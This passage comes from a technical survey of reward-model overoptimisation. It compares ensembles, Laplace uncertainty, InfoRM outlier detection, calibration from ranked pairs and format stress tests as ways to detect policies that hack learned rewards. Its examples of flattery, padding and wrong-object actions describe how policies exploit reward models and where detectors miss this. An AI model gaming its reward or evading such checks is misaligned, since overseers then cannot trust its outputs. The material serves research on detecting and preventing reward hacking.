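The ensemble members' scores need a common zero point. The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same if any constant is added to all of a model's scores for a prompt, and a model whose scores happened to be shifted up by 3 would hardly ever give the lowest one. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the constant near zero.

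A developer can then combine the scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a penalty for disagreement, usually the standard deviation or a multiple of the variance. In this example, five reward models score the correct and flattering responses from the earlier sections.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
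| Correct | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Flattering, one model errs | 8, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 1.2 | −2 | −2.34 | −5.08 |
| Flattering, all models err | 4.2, 4.1, 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.86 | 3.99 |

When one of the five models errs, the mean still favours the flattering response, but the other three rules favour the correct one. All four rules favour the flattering response by a wide margin when all five models make the same error.

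Intermediate cases depend on how strongly the errors correlate. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of c, the error of a five-model average has a standard deviation of √(c + (1 − c)/5), and the models' scores typically spread around their average by √(1 − c). With independent errors, as in the relearning experiment of McKinney and colleagues, averaging makes the error 2.2 times smaller. With c = 0.5, the error is only 1.3 times smaller. With c = 0.9, the average is typically off by about 0.96 while the spread is only 0.32, so a developer who uses the spread as a margin of error would underestimate the error by a factor of three. Adding more models would not help much, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

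### Evidence from ensembles

Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models performed similarly on held-out comparisons. On TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. This held at every model size, on both TL;DR and a dialogue task.

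Some of those disagreements may be harmless, since several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. The scores are more informative. Reward models from other pretraining runs scored a model's chosen answers well below that model's own score, and the drop was smaller for models that shared its pretraining. Some drop is inevitable because the chosen answer's score is partly luck, but luck in fine-tuning alone doesn't explain why shared pretraining made the drop smaller. Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds therefore share many errors. Agreement between reward models also fell during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty, so a developer could watch for falling agreement during a run.

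Ensembles produced modestly better policies than single reward models. With the largest reward models on TL;DR, best-of-n selection beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members did not. Averaging the members' rewards usually worked about as well as any penalty for disagreement, and taking the minimum was generally worse. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead prompted PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, to act as the judge, they found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. A judge that shares training data with the ensemble can miss errors that the ensemble's members have in common.

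*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reached a more favourable conclusion using gold labels. In some experiments, the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Taking the minimum or penalising variance prevented any visible overoptimisation in best-of-n selection, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. The final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Taking the mean still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum or penalising variance also required a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, compared with 0.2 for a single reward model.

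The two studies differ in ways that may explain their conclusions. Human annotators may consistently favour a particular style of answer, which random label flips do not. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences on two of their three tasks. They also trained roughly to convergence at each penalty weight. They point out that measuring reward and KL divergence partway through a run, as the other study did, can evaluate a policy before it has finished optimising.

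A comparison from October 2025 suggests that ensembles still help, but it doesn't settle how best to combine their scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compared policies trained with a new kind of reward model, InfoRM, against policies trained with single models and ensembles. GPT-4 judged the policies' answers to AlpacaFarm prompts. A policy that loses to InfoRM less often is presumably better.

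| Opponent's reward | InfoRM wins / loses, Llama 2 7B | InfoRM wins / loses, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 55.1% / 15.6% | 64.4% / 12.0% |
| Ensemble, mean | 43.2% / 21.2% | 38.8% / 20.8% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 37.5% / 23.8% | 51.7% / 18.2% |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance penalty | 40.3% / 23.6% | 46.5% / 19.5% |

Every ensemble did better against InfoRM than the single reward model, but the best way to combine the ensemble's scores was to take the minimum for Llama 2 and the mean for Mistral. The study also found that policies trained with ensembles still hacked their rewards, but it showed this with InfoRM's own outlier plots, which may favour InfoRM.

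### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues documented five changes in behaviour that their ensembles failed to prevent. On the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Summaries on TL;DR doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. On another summarisation task, where the reward measured only factual consistency, summaries became short and dropped numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims can contain fewer errors.

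The cause seems to vary. Annotators preferred slightly longer summaries on TL;DR, so the reward models may have learned a weak preference from the data and extended it far beyond the lengths they had seen. The data show no such preference for lists, so there the reward models must have picked up the same association in some other way. Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failures by noting that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same direction. (The next section returns to this underestimation with measurements from robot planning.)

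High disagreement justifies suspicion more than low disagreement justifies trust. Low disagreement is even less reassuring when the policy was trained against an ensemble, because training has already steered it away from answers on which the members differ. The errors left for it to exploit are mostly those the members share.

### Uncertainty from the curvature of the training loss

Training and storing several reward models takes a lot of compute and memory, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for estimating uncertainty from a single model. The Laplace approximation does this using the Hessian of the reward model's training loss. If the loss stays flat as a weight changes, the training comparisons don't determine that weight, and any score that depends on it is uncertain.

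Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, apply the method in four steps.

1. Train the reward model as usual, with a prior that keeps its weights near zero, and call the fitted weights θ̂.
2. Compute the Hessian H of the total loss at θ̂, including the prior's contribution. The approximation treats the plausible weights as normally distributed around θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹.
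3. For each answer, compute g, the gradient of its score with respect to the weights. The variance of the score is then gᵀH⁻¹g.
4. Subtract a multiple of that variance, or of its square root, from the score.

For example, suppose a reward model scores an answer as w₁ times its correctness plus w₂ times its flattery, and the prior gives each weight a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In 100 comparisons, the answers differ only in correctness, by 1, and annotators choose the more correct answer 74 times. In two more, the answers differ only in flattery, also by 1, and annotators choose the more flattering answer both times. The fitted weights are 0.99 for correctness and 0.67 for flattery.

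When the two answers in a comparison differ by 1 in one feature, the comparison adds p(1 − p) to the second derivative of the loss with respect to that feature's weight, where p is the predicted probability of the choice. The prior adds 1. The second derivative is therefore 100 × 0.197 + 1 = 20.7 for correctness and 2 × 0.224 + 1 = 1.45 for flattery. The variances are the inverses of these, 0.048 and 0.69. The table gives scores for two answers, one with a correctness of 2 and no flattery, and the other with a flattery of 4 and no correctness.

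| Answer | Comparisons that vary this feature | Score | Standard deviation | Score minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1.99 | 0.44 | 1.55 |
| Flattering | 2 | 2.70 | 3.33 | −0.63 |
| Flattering, after biased labelling | 100 | 3.98 | 0.88 | 3.10 |

The flattering answer has the higher plain score, but the penalty reverses the order because only two comparisons support that score. In the last row, annotators compared flattering answers 100 times and chose the more flattering one 74 times. The model's uncertainty about flattery is now low, so the penalty no longer helps. The approximation measures how many comparisons support a score and how consistently they do so, regardless of the annotators' reasons.

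Yang and colleagues tested the method on a 70-million-parameter reward model, with labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. To keep the Hessian manageable, they applied the approximation only to the LoRA weights, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, the gold reward eventually fell when they used the plain scores, and the uncertainty penalty improved it considerably. The penalty also grew with n, as expected if selecting from more answers favours less familiar ones. Penalising the variance worked about as well as penalising the standard deviation.

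The approximation has the same weakness as ensembles that share their pretraining, because it treats the network's features as fixed. If a network encodes correct and confident answers in the same way, estimating uncertainty about the weights cannot distinguish them. Eisenstein and colleagues raise the same concern about analytical methods that cover only the uncertainty due to a limited number of comparisons. Among newer Bayesian designs, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward itself as a random variable and updates its distribution from a few demonstrations. It also cites work from 2025 in which ensembles with probabilistic outputs improved both benchmark scores and the policies trained on the ensembles' rewards.

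### Outliers in an information-bottleneck space

InfoRM looks for unfamiliar outputs directly. It has an encoder, which turns each answer into 128 or 256 numbers with some random noise, and a decoder, which computes the reward from them. Researchers call these numbers the latent representation. Training maximises

log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β · KL,

where the KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution for each of the two answers is from a standard normal distribution. Moving the mean of one latent number from 0 to m costs m²/2 nats, so the encoder gains by doing so only if the information helps predict which answer annotators preferred. This is the information bottleneck, which should discard details irrelevant to the labels.

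The detector in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* then works as follows.

1. Encode a sample of answers from the supervised policy, the model before reinforcement learning, and another sample from the trained policy.
2. Calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the supervised policy's representations.
3. For each representation s from the trained policy, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ), which counts a deviation more heavily in directions where the supervised policy's answers vary little.
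4. Calculate the probability that an answer from the supervised policy would lie at least that far out, assuming a normal distribution, and flag the answer if the probability is below a threshold such as 0.01.
5. Report the share of the trained policy's answers that the detector flags.

For example, suppose there are only two latent numbers, with means of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25. Answers at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but their squared distances scaled by variance are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16. The 1% threshold for two dimensions is 9.2, so the detector flags only the second answer. For 128 dimensions the threshold is about 168.

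The researchers tested the detector on four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. Answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking lay much farther out than the trained policies' other answers. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply in the runs that went wrong. That share can guide both early stopping and the choice of settings. It climbed late in training only when β was below 0.1.

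These results depend on labels from GPT-4, which was instructed to count severe repetition, needless refusal and wandering off topic as hacking. This definition excludes a fluent answer with a wrong conclusion, so the experiments do not show whether the detector would flag one. The researchers had no gold reward for these runs. The 1% threshold is also less exact than it seems, because they discarded extreme answers from the supervised policy before applying the test. This makes the remaining answers look less varied, which can raise the false-alarm rate.

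In the latent space of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Even in InfoRM's latent space, straight-line distance did not separate hacked answers from normal ones. The assumption that errors lie far from familiar outputs held only in InfoRM's carefully built space and under one measure of distance, so a developer cannot expect it to hold in another representation.

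A derivation in the same paper connects distance with the uncertainty of a score. Suppose the reward is linear, r = wᵀh, where h is the centred representation, and suppose the true weights lie within a region (w − ŵ)ᵀΣ(w − ŵ) ≤ B around the fitted weights ŵ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest score consistent with that region is

ŵᵀh − √B · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h).

The second square root is the Mahalanobis distance. The Laplace variance has the same form, with H in place of Σ, so both methods penalise an answer for pointing in directions that the data leave undetermined. The derivation assumes that the compared answers came from the supervised policy, but the experiments used comparisons from datasets that Anthropic had published before any of the four models existed. The detector measured distance from the supervised policy's outputs, which may therefore differ from distance from the reward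 model's training data.

### Reading the policy's hidden states

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, use a different internal representation, the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers its layers compute while processing an answer. They found that two answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and this gap widened in deeper layers.

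R2M feeds the last layer's hidden states into the reward model and gives them more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as preferred and rejected, and retrains a small part of the reward model on these pairs without new human labels.

With Llama 3 8B as the policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences, rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The hidden states contributed to the higher win rate, since retraining only the output layer on the reward model's own choices, without hidden states, gave 31.8%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 26.4%.

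R2M improves a reward model but does not flag or estimate its errors. Its labels come from the reward model's own ranking, so if the model scores a flattering answer highest, retraining treats that answer as preferred and reinforces the mistake. The benchmark gains suggest that such mistakes were not dominant in these experiments, but R2M could not detect them if they were. R2M also moved the policy farther from its reference. Huang and colleagues take the benchmark gains as evidence that this movement was in the right direction, whereas a distance test would have flagged it as a possible problem.

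### Improvements that look like outliers

A policy cannot become much better without producing outputs that were rare before. Eisenstein and colleagues note, in discussing KL penalties, that developers want the policy to move away from the reference policy whenever they can be confident that its reward will improve. The same applies to any penalty on unfamiliar outputs.

Suppose the learned reward is exactly right and equals one coordinate of a normally distributed latent space. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers raises that coordinate by about 3.2 standard deviations. In two dimensions, the 1% threshold flags about 80% of the chosen answers, although each is the best of its group. In 128 dimensions, it flags only about 4%, because random variation in the other 127 hides most of the change. An artefact that moved just as far in one direction would be equally hard to detect, so whether the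 detector flags a change depends on how many directions the change affects as well as on whether it is an improvement.

In practice, penalising distance did not hold policies back much. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, adding a Mahalanobis penalty to InfoRM made almost no difference for Llama 2 on AlpacaFarm, with 28.6% wins and 27.6% losses against InfoRM alone. On prompts about harmful requests, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking, the penalised policy won 39.2% and lost 16.3%. However, these policies may not have improved enough for real improvements to take them far from familiar responses. A policy that found a new and better way to solve a problem would be a harder test of the penalty.

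The opposite failure occurs when annotators prefer flattering or padded answers. Every member of an ensemble then learns the bias, the Laplace variance shrinks as biased labels accumulate, and the information bottleneck retains the feature because it predicts the labels. If the supervised policy already writes such answers, they are not outliers either. Training against InfoRM did produce shorter answers than training against a standard reward model, which suggests that compression can weaken a superficial cue when the labels depend mainly on something else. However, the bottleneck's training objective does not favour removing a cue that the labels depend on.

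Disagreement and distance are most useful for deciding which outputs people should judge first. A developer who sends annotators only the outputs that these measures flag will miss the errors that all the reward models share, so annotators should also judge some outputs chosen at random.

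## Fresh judgements of the policy's own outputs

By the two-worlds argument, telling an artefact from a genuine optimum requires information about outputs like those the policy now produces. New labels for such outputs provide this information, but they cost more than the tests described so far. Developers may therefore prefer to rely on a figure they already have, the reward model's accuracy on comparisons held out of its training data.

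### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training comparisons, but optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in both. Liu and colleagues point out that good predictions on the old outputs therefore do not guarantee good behaviour on the new ones. In the one-dimensional example, comparisons between outputs from 0 to 7 would not reveal the narrow false peak at 8, even if they were held out.

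In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the gold standard. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

This is partly because some errors matter much more than others. In a simple policy with one logit per output, training raises an output's logit at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. An error on an output that still scores below the policy's average is usually harmless, because training makes that output less likely anyway. An error can even help, as in one simulation by Shang and colleagues where the best output was worth 1, a more probable mediocre output 0.8, and all others −1. With correct rewards, the policy first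 stalled on the mediocre output. When they wrongly scored that output −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

They also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly affect training. The proof covers training of a fixed length, and the threshold for "sufficiently improbable" shrinks exponentially with that length. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier three-response example, where a flattering response that began at 1% probability came to dominate under a weak penalty.

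They used these results to build a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a misranking if the rejected answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which reward models that clearly differed in how well they predicted preferences led to policies of similar quality, averaged over 12 control tasks.

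### Search against an accurate reward model

In their preprint *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured a reward model's accuracy on the options an optimiser is choosing between. They studied simulated robots that plan by search. The planner repeats four steps.

1. Start from the actions that a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour, would take over the next 20 steps.
2. Add random noise to these actions to make 256 proposals.
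3. Simulate each proposal and add up its learned reward to get a score.
4. Average the proposals with weights proportional to exp(score/λ), and execute the first action of the result.

The temperature λ plays the same role as the KL penalty weight τ. Gentle search uses λ = 3, while hard search uses λ = 0.01, which comes close to picking the top-scoring proposal. In the main experiments, the planner uses the exact simulator, so errors about physics cannot explain its failures.

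Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips for two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They agreed with the true reward on 73% of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of the Hopper pairs. For tasks with a robot arm, a program that imitated noisy annotators labelled up to 2,000 pairs. Bakshi and Bose themselves also compared clips of the drawer and plate tasks, without seeing each clip's true return (its total true reward). When they preferred one clip, their choice matched the true return more than 97% of the time.

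| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Open drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Open drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Slide plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The table gives average true returns. Hard search against the learned reward did worse than the cloned policy in every row. Hard search against the true reward did better than the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper, where the robot usually fell over beyond the planner's 20-step horizon. More labels helped in only one task. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search reached 948 on the drawer but 319 on the plate.

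A reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still score the planner's own proposals poorly. The reward model with 500 drawer labels predicted 88% of held-out comparisons correctly, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. If scores and returns are jointly normal, it ordered about 52% of pairs of proposals correctly. The Hopper reward model showed the reverse pattern, with a per-step correlation of 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals. A third reward model, which scored camera images of the drawer, had a held-out accuracy of 87%, yet hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 run of 10.

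A possible reason is that a planner chooses among small variations of one plan, so it depends on close comparisons, which annotators find hardest and which have little effect on measured accuracy. The evidence comes from the human drawer labels. They produced the most accurate reward model in the study, at 97%, but hard search against it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. The annotator had called 55 of the 300 pairs too close to decide. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they kept only the pairs the annotator had decided, it never opened the drawer, even with those pairs in the correct order. Human labels did better than synthetic ones on the plate task, however, where hard search scored 1,066 with 300 human labels and 499 with synthetic labels on the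 same pairs.

A test based on distance from the training data would also have given a wrong answer in one task, where the robot opened a window. Most of the states it visited lay outside the labelled data even without search, yet hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels.

Disagreement among an ensemble of five reward models also gave a misleading margin of error, underestimating the spread of their actual errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

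### The covariance identity

One identity explains why the correlation over the planner's proposals matters. It applies to any policy that reweights a reference policy exponentially, including the exact optimum under a KL penalty. Write η for 1/τ, or 1/λ in the planner, so that a larger η means harder selection. The policy is

p_η(y) = π₀(y) · exp(η · r(y))/Z(η),

where Z(η) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

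1. The derivative of log Z(η) is E[r], the average learned reward under p_η.
2. Each probability therefore changes at the rate p_η(y) · (r(y) − E[r]), so outputs that score above the current average become more likely.
3. Multiplying by the true reward R(y) and summing over outputs gives

dE[R]/dη = E[R · r] − E[R] · E[r] = Cov(R, r).

As selection for learned reward gets stronger, the average true reward therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and learned reward under the current policy. The average rises while this covariance is positive and falls once it turns negative, as in the three-response example.

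| Policy | η | Average true reward | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| τ = 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| τ = 2 | 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.23 |

The covariance reaches zero when τ is about 3.3, where the true reward peaks. At τ = 2, the covariance shows that training has already gone too far. Comparing the policy with the reference would suggest only that training had helped, because the policy is still slightly better.

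The covariance also equals half the average of (R₁ − R₂)(r₁ − r₂) over pairs of outputs drawn independently from the current policy. Annotators could estimate it by judging such pairs, but they would have to say which output is better and by how much. At τ = 2, the learned reward ranks 81% of the pairs of different responses correctly, because most of them pair the vague response with the correct one. The covariance is still negative because the errors on the other 19% are so large. High accuracy on the policy's own outputs therefore does not rule out overoptimisation.

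For small η, the identity implies that the true reward rises by about √2 · ρ · σ_R for each unit of √KL, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over the reference policy's outputs and σ_R is the standard deviation of the true reward over those outputs. This gives a reason to plot reward against √KL, as Gao and colleagues did, and it replaces the infinite initial slope of their reinforcement learning formula with a finite one. In the planner, the predicted initial slope was within 6% of the measured one in 11 of 13 settings. At larger values of √KL, a curve of the form ad − bd², where d is √KL, fitted each task with an R² between 0.79 and 0.99. Gao and colleagues found the same form for best-of-n.

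The identity describes exact reweighting. A network that has not converged, or that cannot represent p_η, may follow a different path.

### When no gain can be certified

Bakshi and Bose also ask what a planner can guarantee when only the size of the reward model's errors is known. A proposal's error is its score minus its true return. Let σ_e and σ_r be the standard deviations of the errors and the scores over the proposals. Let w be the planner's weight on a proposal divided by the weight it would have if all proposals were weighted equally, and let s be the standard deviation of w. Then s² is the χ² divergence that appeared in Laidlaw and colleagues' formula.

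1. Selecting proposals changes the average score by Cov(w, score) and the average true return by Cov(w, return).
2. The difference between these gains is Cov(w, error), which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits to σ_e · s.
3. The planner can therefore guarantee a true gain of Cov(w, score) − σ_e · s, and no more, since an error proportional to w − 1 makes the loss exactly that large.
4. By the same inequality, Cov(w, score) is at most σ_r · s. If σ_e is at least as large as σ_r, the guarantee cannot exceed zero, and the planner gets zero by not searching.

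In the last case, the proposals might all be equally good, with every difference between their scores due to error. If σ_e is smaller than σ_r, some gain is certain. The best guarantee comes from weighting each proposal in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and giving it no weight if it scores below the cutoff.

Suppose 256 proposals have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5.

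| Selection | s | Gain in average score | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best half, equally | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Proportional to excess over 0.24 | 1.7 | 1.40 | 0.53 |
| Single best | 16.0 | 2.8 | −5.2 |

Picking the highest-scoring proposal gives the largest gain in score but the weakest guarantee, because one large error could explain why that proposal scored highest. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so picking the highest scorer may still do better on average. In the planner's recorded proposals, hard search gained more on average than the cautious rule in 10 of 13 settings. But at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations, and a robot that plans at every step has many chances to meet such a state.

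If the returns are rescaled to fit the scores as closely as possible, σ_e equals σ_r · √(1 − ρ²). Bakshi and Bose conclude from this that a planner can certify a gain exactly when ρ is positive. They also need to assume, but do not state, that the rescaling preserves the sign of the returns, because the formula makes σ_e smaller than σ_r even when ρ is negative. They used an AI model, Claude, for the derivations and reviewed the results themselves. The main proofs are otherwise sound, but they cover only the selection among proposals at a given state, not the return of a whole episode.

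### Calibrating from 100 ranked pairs

The rule needs σ_e, which depends on the true returns. Bakshi and Bose estimate it from a small set of fresh judgements.

1. Take 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and have someone rank each pair.
2. Calculate c, the share of pairs that the reward model orders in the same way.
3. Estimate the correlation as sin(π(c − ½)), which is exact for jointly normal scores and returns. A share of 0.5 gives 0, and a share of 0.75 gives 0.71.
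4. Set σ_e to σ_r · √(1 − ρ²) at each step and choose the weights that give the best guarantee. If the estimated correlation is zero or negative, do not search.

They tested five independent calibration sets per task, with rankings based on true returns. Every run on the drawer and plate tasks succeeded, with average returns of 840 and 959. Hard search on the same five reward models scored 611 and 351. With the reward model trained on human drawer labels, every calibration set led the planner not to search, which gave a return of 852.

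These results show more protection from harm than improvement. The cloned policy, which used no learned reward, did better than the calibrated planner in every row of the earlier table except Hopper, where the planner scored 539 and the cloned policy 502. The rule also gave up some of the gain available in the window task.

The normal approximation could fail when errors are rare and large. In the three-response example at τ = 2, an agreement of 81% would give an estimated correlation of 0.82, although the true correlation is negative. The sample is also small. With 100 pairs, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.16 if the reward model orders half of all pairs correctly, so a correlation of 0.07 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

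Fresh labels helped more when Bakshi and Bose used them for training. They used half of their 500 drawer labels on clips of the planner's own behaviour, and hard search then scored 834 instead of 504. Combining these labels with an ensemble that subtracted its standard deviation raised the return to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

### Predicting which errors will grow

Judging the initial policy's outputs can also warn of an error before training starts. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied robots that act on the wrong object. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots against a written instruction. The researchers read the actual outcome from the simulator's state, which is not an input to Robometer.

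After training, the success rate had risen by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer had also risen, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the first run's increase in wrong-drawer failures.

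Robometer ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures only slightly more often than chance, though its overall accuracy looked good too. A randomly chosen success from the initial policy outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. In 352 of the 424 failures, the robot achieved little, and successes outscored those 91% of the time. Successes outscored the other 72, the wrong-drawer failures, only 54% of the time. The overall 85% is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of failures of each kind.

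The covariance identity predicts how training on these scores will change the policy. If R is 1 for a wrong-drawer failure and 0 otherwise, its covariance with the score is the frequency of wrong-drawer failures multiplied by the difference between their average score and the overall average. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, slightly below the successes at 0.64 but far above the overall average of 0.32, and training replaced low-scoring failures with both.

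Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that involves running the initial policy once, labelling each attempt by type, scoring it, and comparing the average score for each type. They also applied it to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The initial policy picked a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the red cube. The relevant comparison was therefore between the average scores of decoy stacks and correct stacks.

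| Task and reward | Wrong-object average | Average it must exceed | Prediction | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rises | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rises | 14%, 26% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No rise | 14%, 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rises | 20%, 69% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No rise | 20%, 0% |

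RoboReward-8B is another video-scoring model. In the re-rendering repair, the researchers return every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, render the images again, and have Robometer score the new images. The small rise in the third row matched the rise under the true completion signal.

Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine studies, and it gave the right answer in all of them. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. In two other arrangements of the cubes, they predicted that wrong-object stacks would not rise, and these fell from 18% to zero. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8% of trials before training, 24% after training on Robometer and 11% after training on the re-rendered reward.

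The check needs between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. However, somebody has to think of the category "wrong object" first, and the initial policy has to make that mistake often enough for the average score of those attempts to be reliable. The formula cannot predict behaviour that appears only during training. Choosing the right comparison group also required knowing how the initial policy chose between cubes.

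Whether the Robometer policy counts as an artefact depends on what people value. Its success rate was 3.7 points below that of the policy trained on task completion, but the interval for the difference reached zero, so the two are hard to separate on success alone. The Robometer policy is clearly worse if opening the wrong drawer does damage.

### Changing the surface and keeping the content

Re-rendering alters one feature that should not affect the score and keeps the rest of the attempt. Researchers have tried similar tests on text. In Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, the method makes two sets of variants of each answer. The first set changes only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and the second rewords or condenses the content and keeps the format. Write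 F for the average loss of score when the format changes and C for the average loss when the content changes. The test flags the answer if

F/(F + C + ε)

exceeds a threshold of about 0.6, where ε is a small constant. An automatic check rejects variants that drift too far in meaning. People agreed that the accepted variants were equivalent in 87% of a sample.

The full system adds two other detectors, one of which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. The headline result, on 1,200 human-labelled pairs of answers, is that 74.2% of the system's flags were correct and it caught 78.6% of the cases of gaming. Those figures match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge; the averages over all eight are 72.0% and 75.6%. Removing the content-preserving test lowered the F1 score, which combines the two measures, from 0.734 to 0.694.

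The same paper reports that, across 15 reinforcement learning environments, 78.4% of flags were correct and 81.7% of cases were caught. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported those numbers for a set of six detectors, none of which compares altered versions of an output, so they are not evidence for the content-preserving test.

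The paper's theorem is meant to show that a flag implies a minimum overestimate, but its proof omits the judge's error on the reformatted answer, so it does not fully support the test either. Suppose an answer is worth 8 with or without its headers, and a judge scores it 8 with them and 5 without. The format sensitivity is 3, but the judge has underrated the version without headers and has not overrated the original. The ratio can also exceed 1, the intended top of its scale, when C is negative. In one of the paper's own examples, F is 0.31 and C is −0.12, which gives a ratio of about 1.6.

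Akter and colleagues tested the method where it is weakest, on answers containing confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations. The content-preserving test caught only 12% to 18% of these, because such faults remain when the format changes. Tracking the correlation with human ratings caught 67% to 71%, but this requires fresh human judgements.

Rewriting can also introduce unintended changes. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a language model rewrote a text that started with a vowel so that it started with a consonant. The model also corrected typing errors, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing only these two scores would suggest that the vowel accounted for the whole 2-point difference. *RATE* instead has the model rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, then compares the two rewrites. Both scored −5.6, so the vowel had no effect. With this correction, much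 of the apparent length bias in reward models may disappear. A developer who adds padding to test for length bias should likewise check that the padding changes only the length.

### How many comparisons to buy

A developer who suspects that a policy is an artefact can have annotators compare its answers with those of a policy that scores lower on the learned reward, such as an earlier checkpoint. If they clearly prefer the lower-scoring policy's answers, the higher score is probably misleading.

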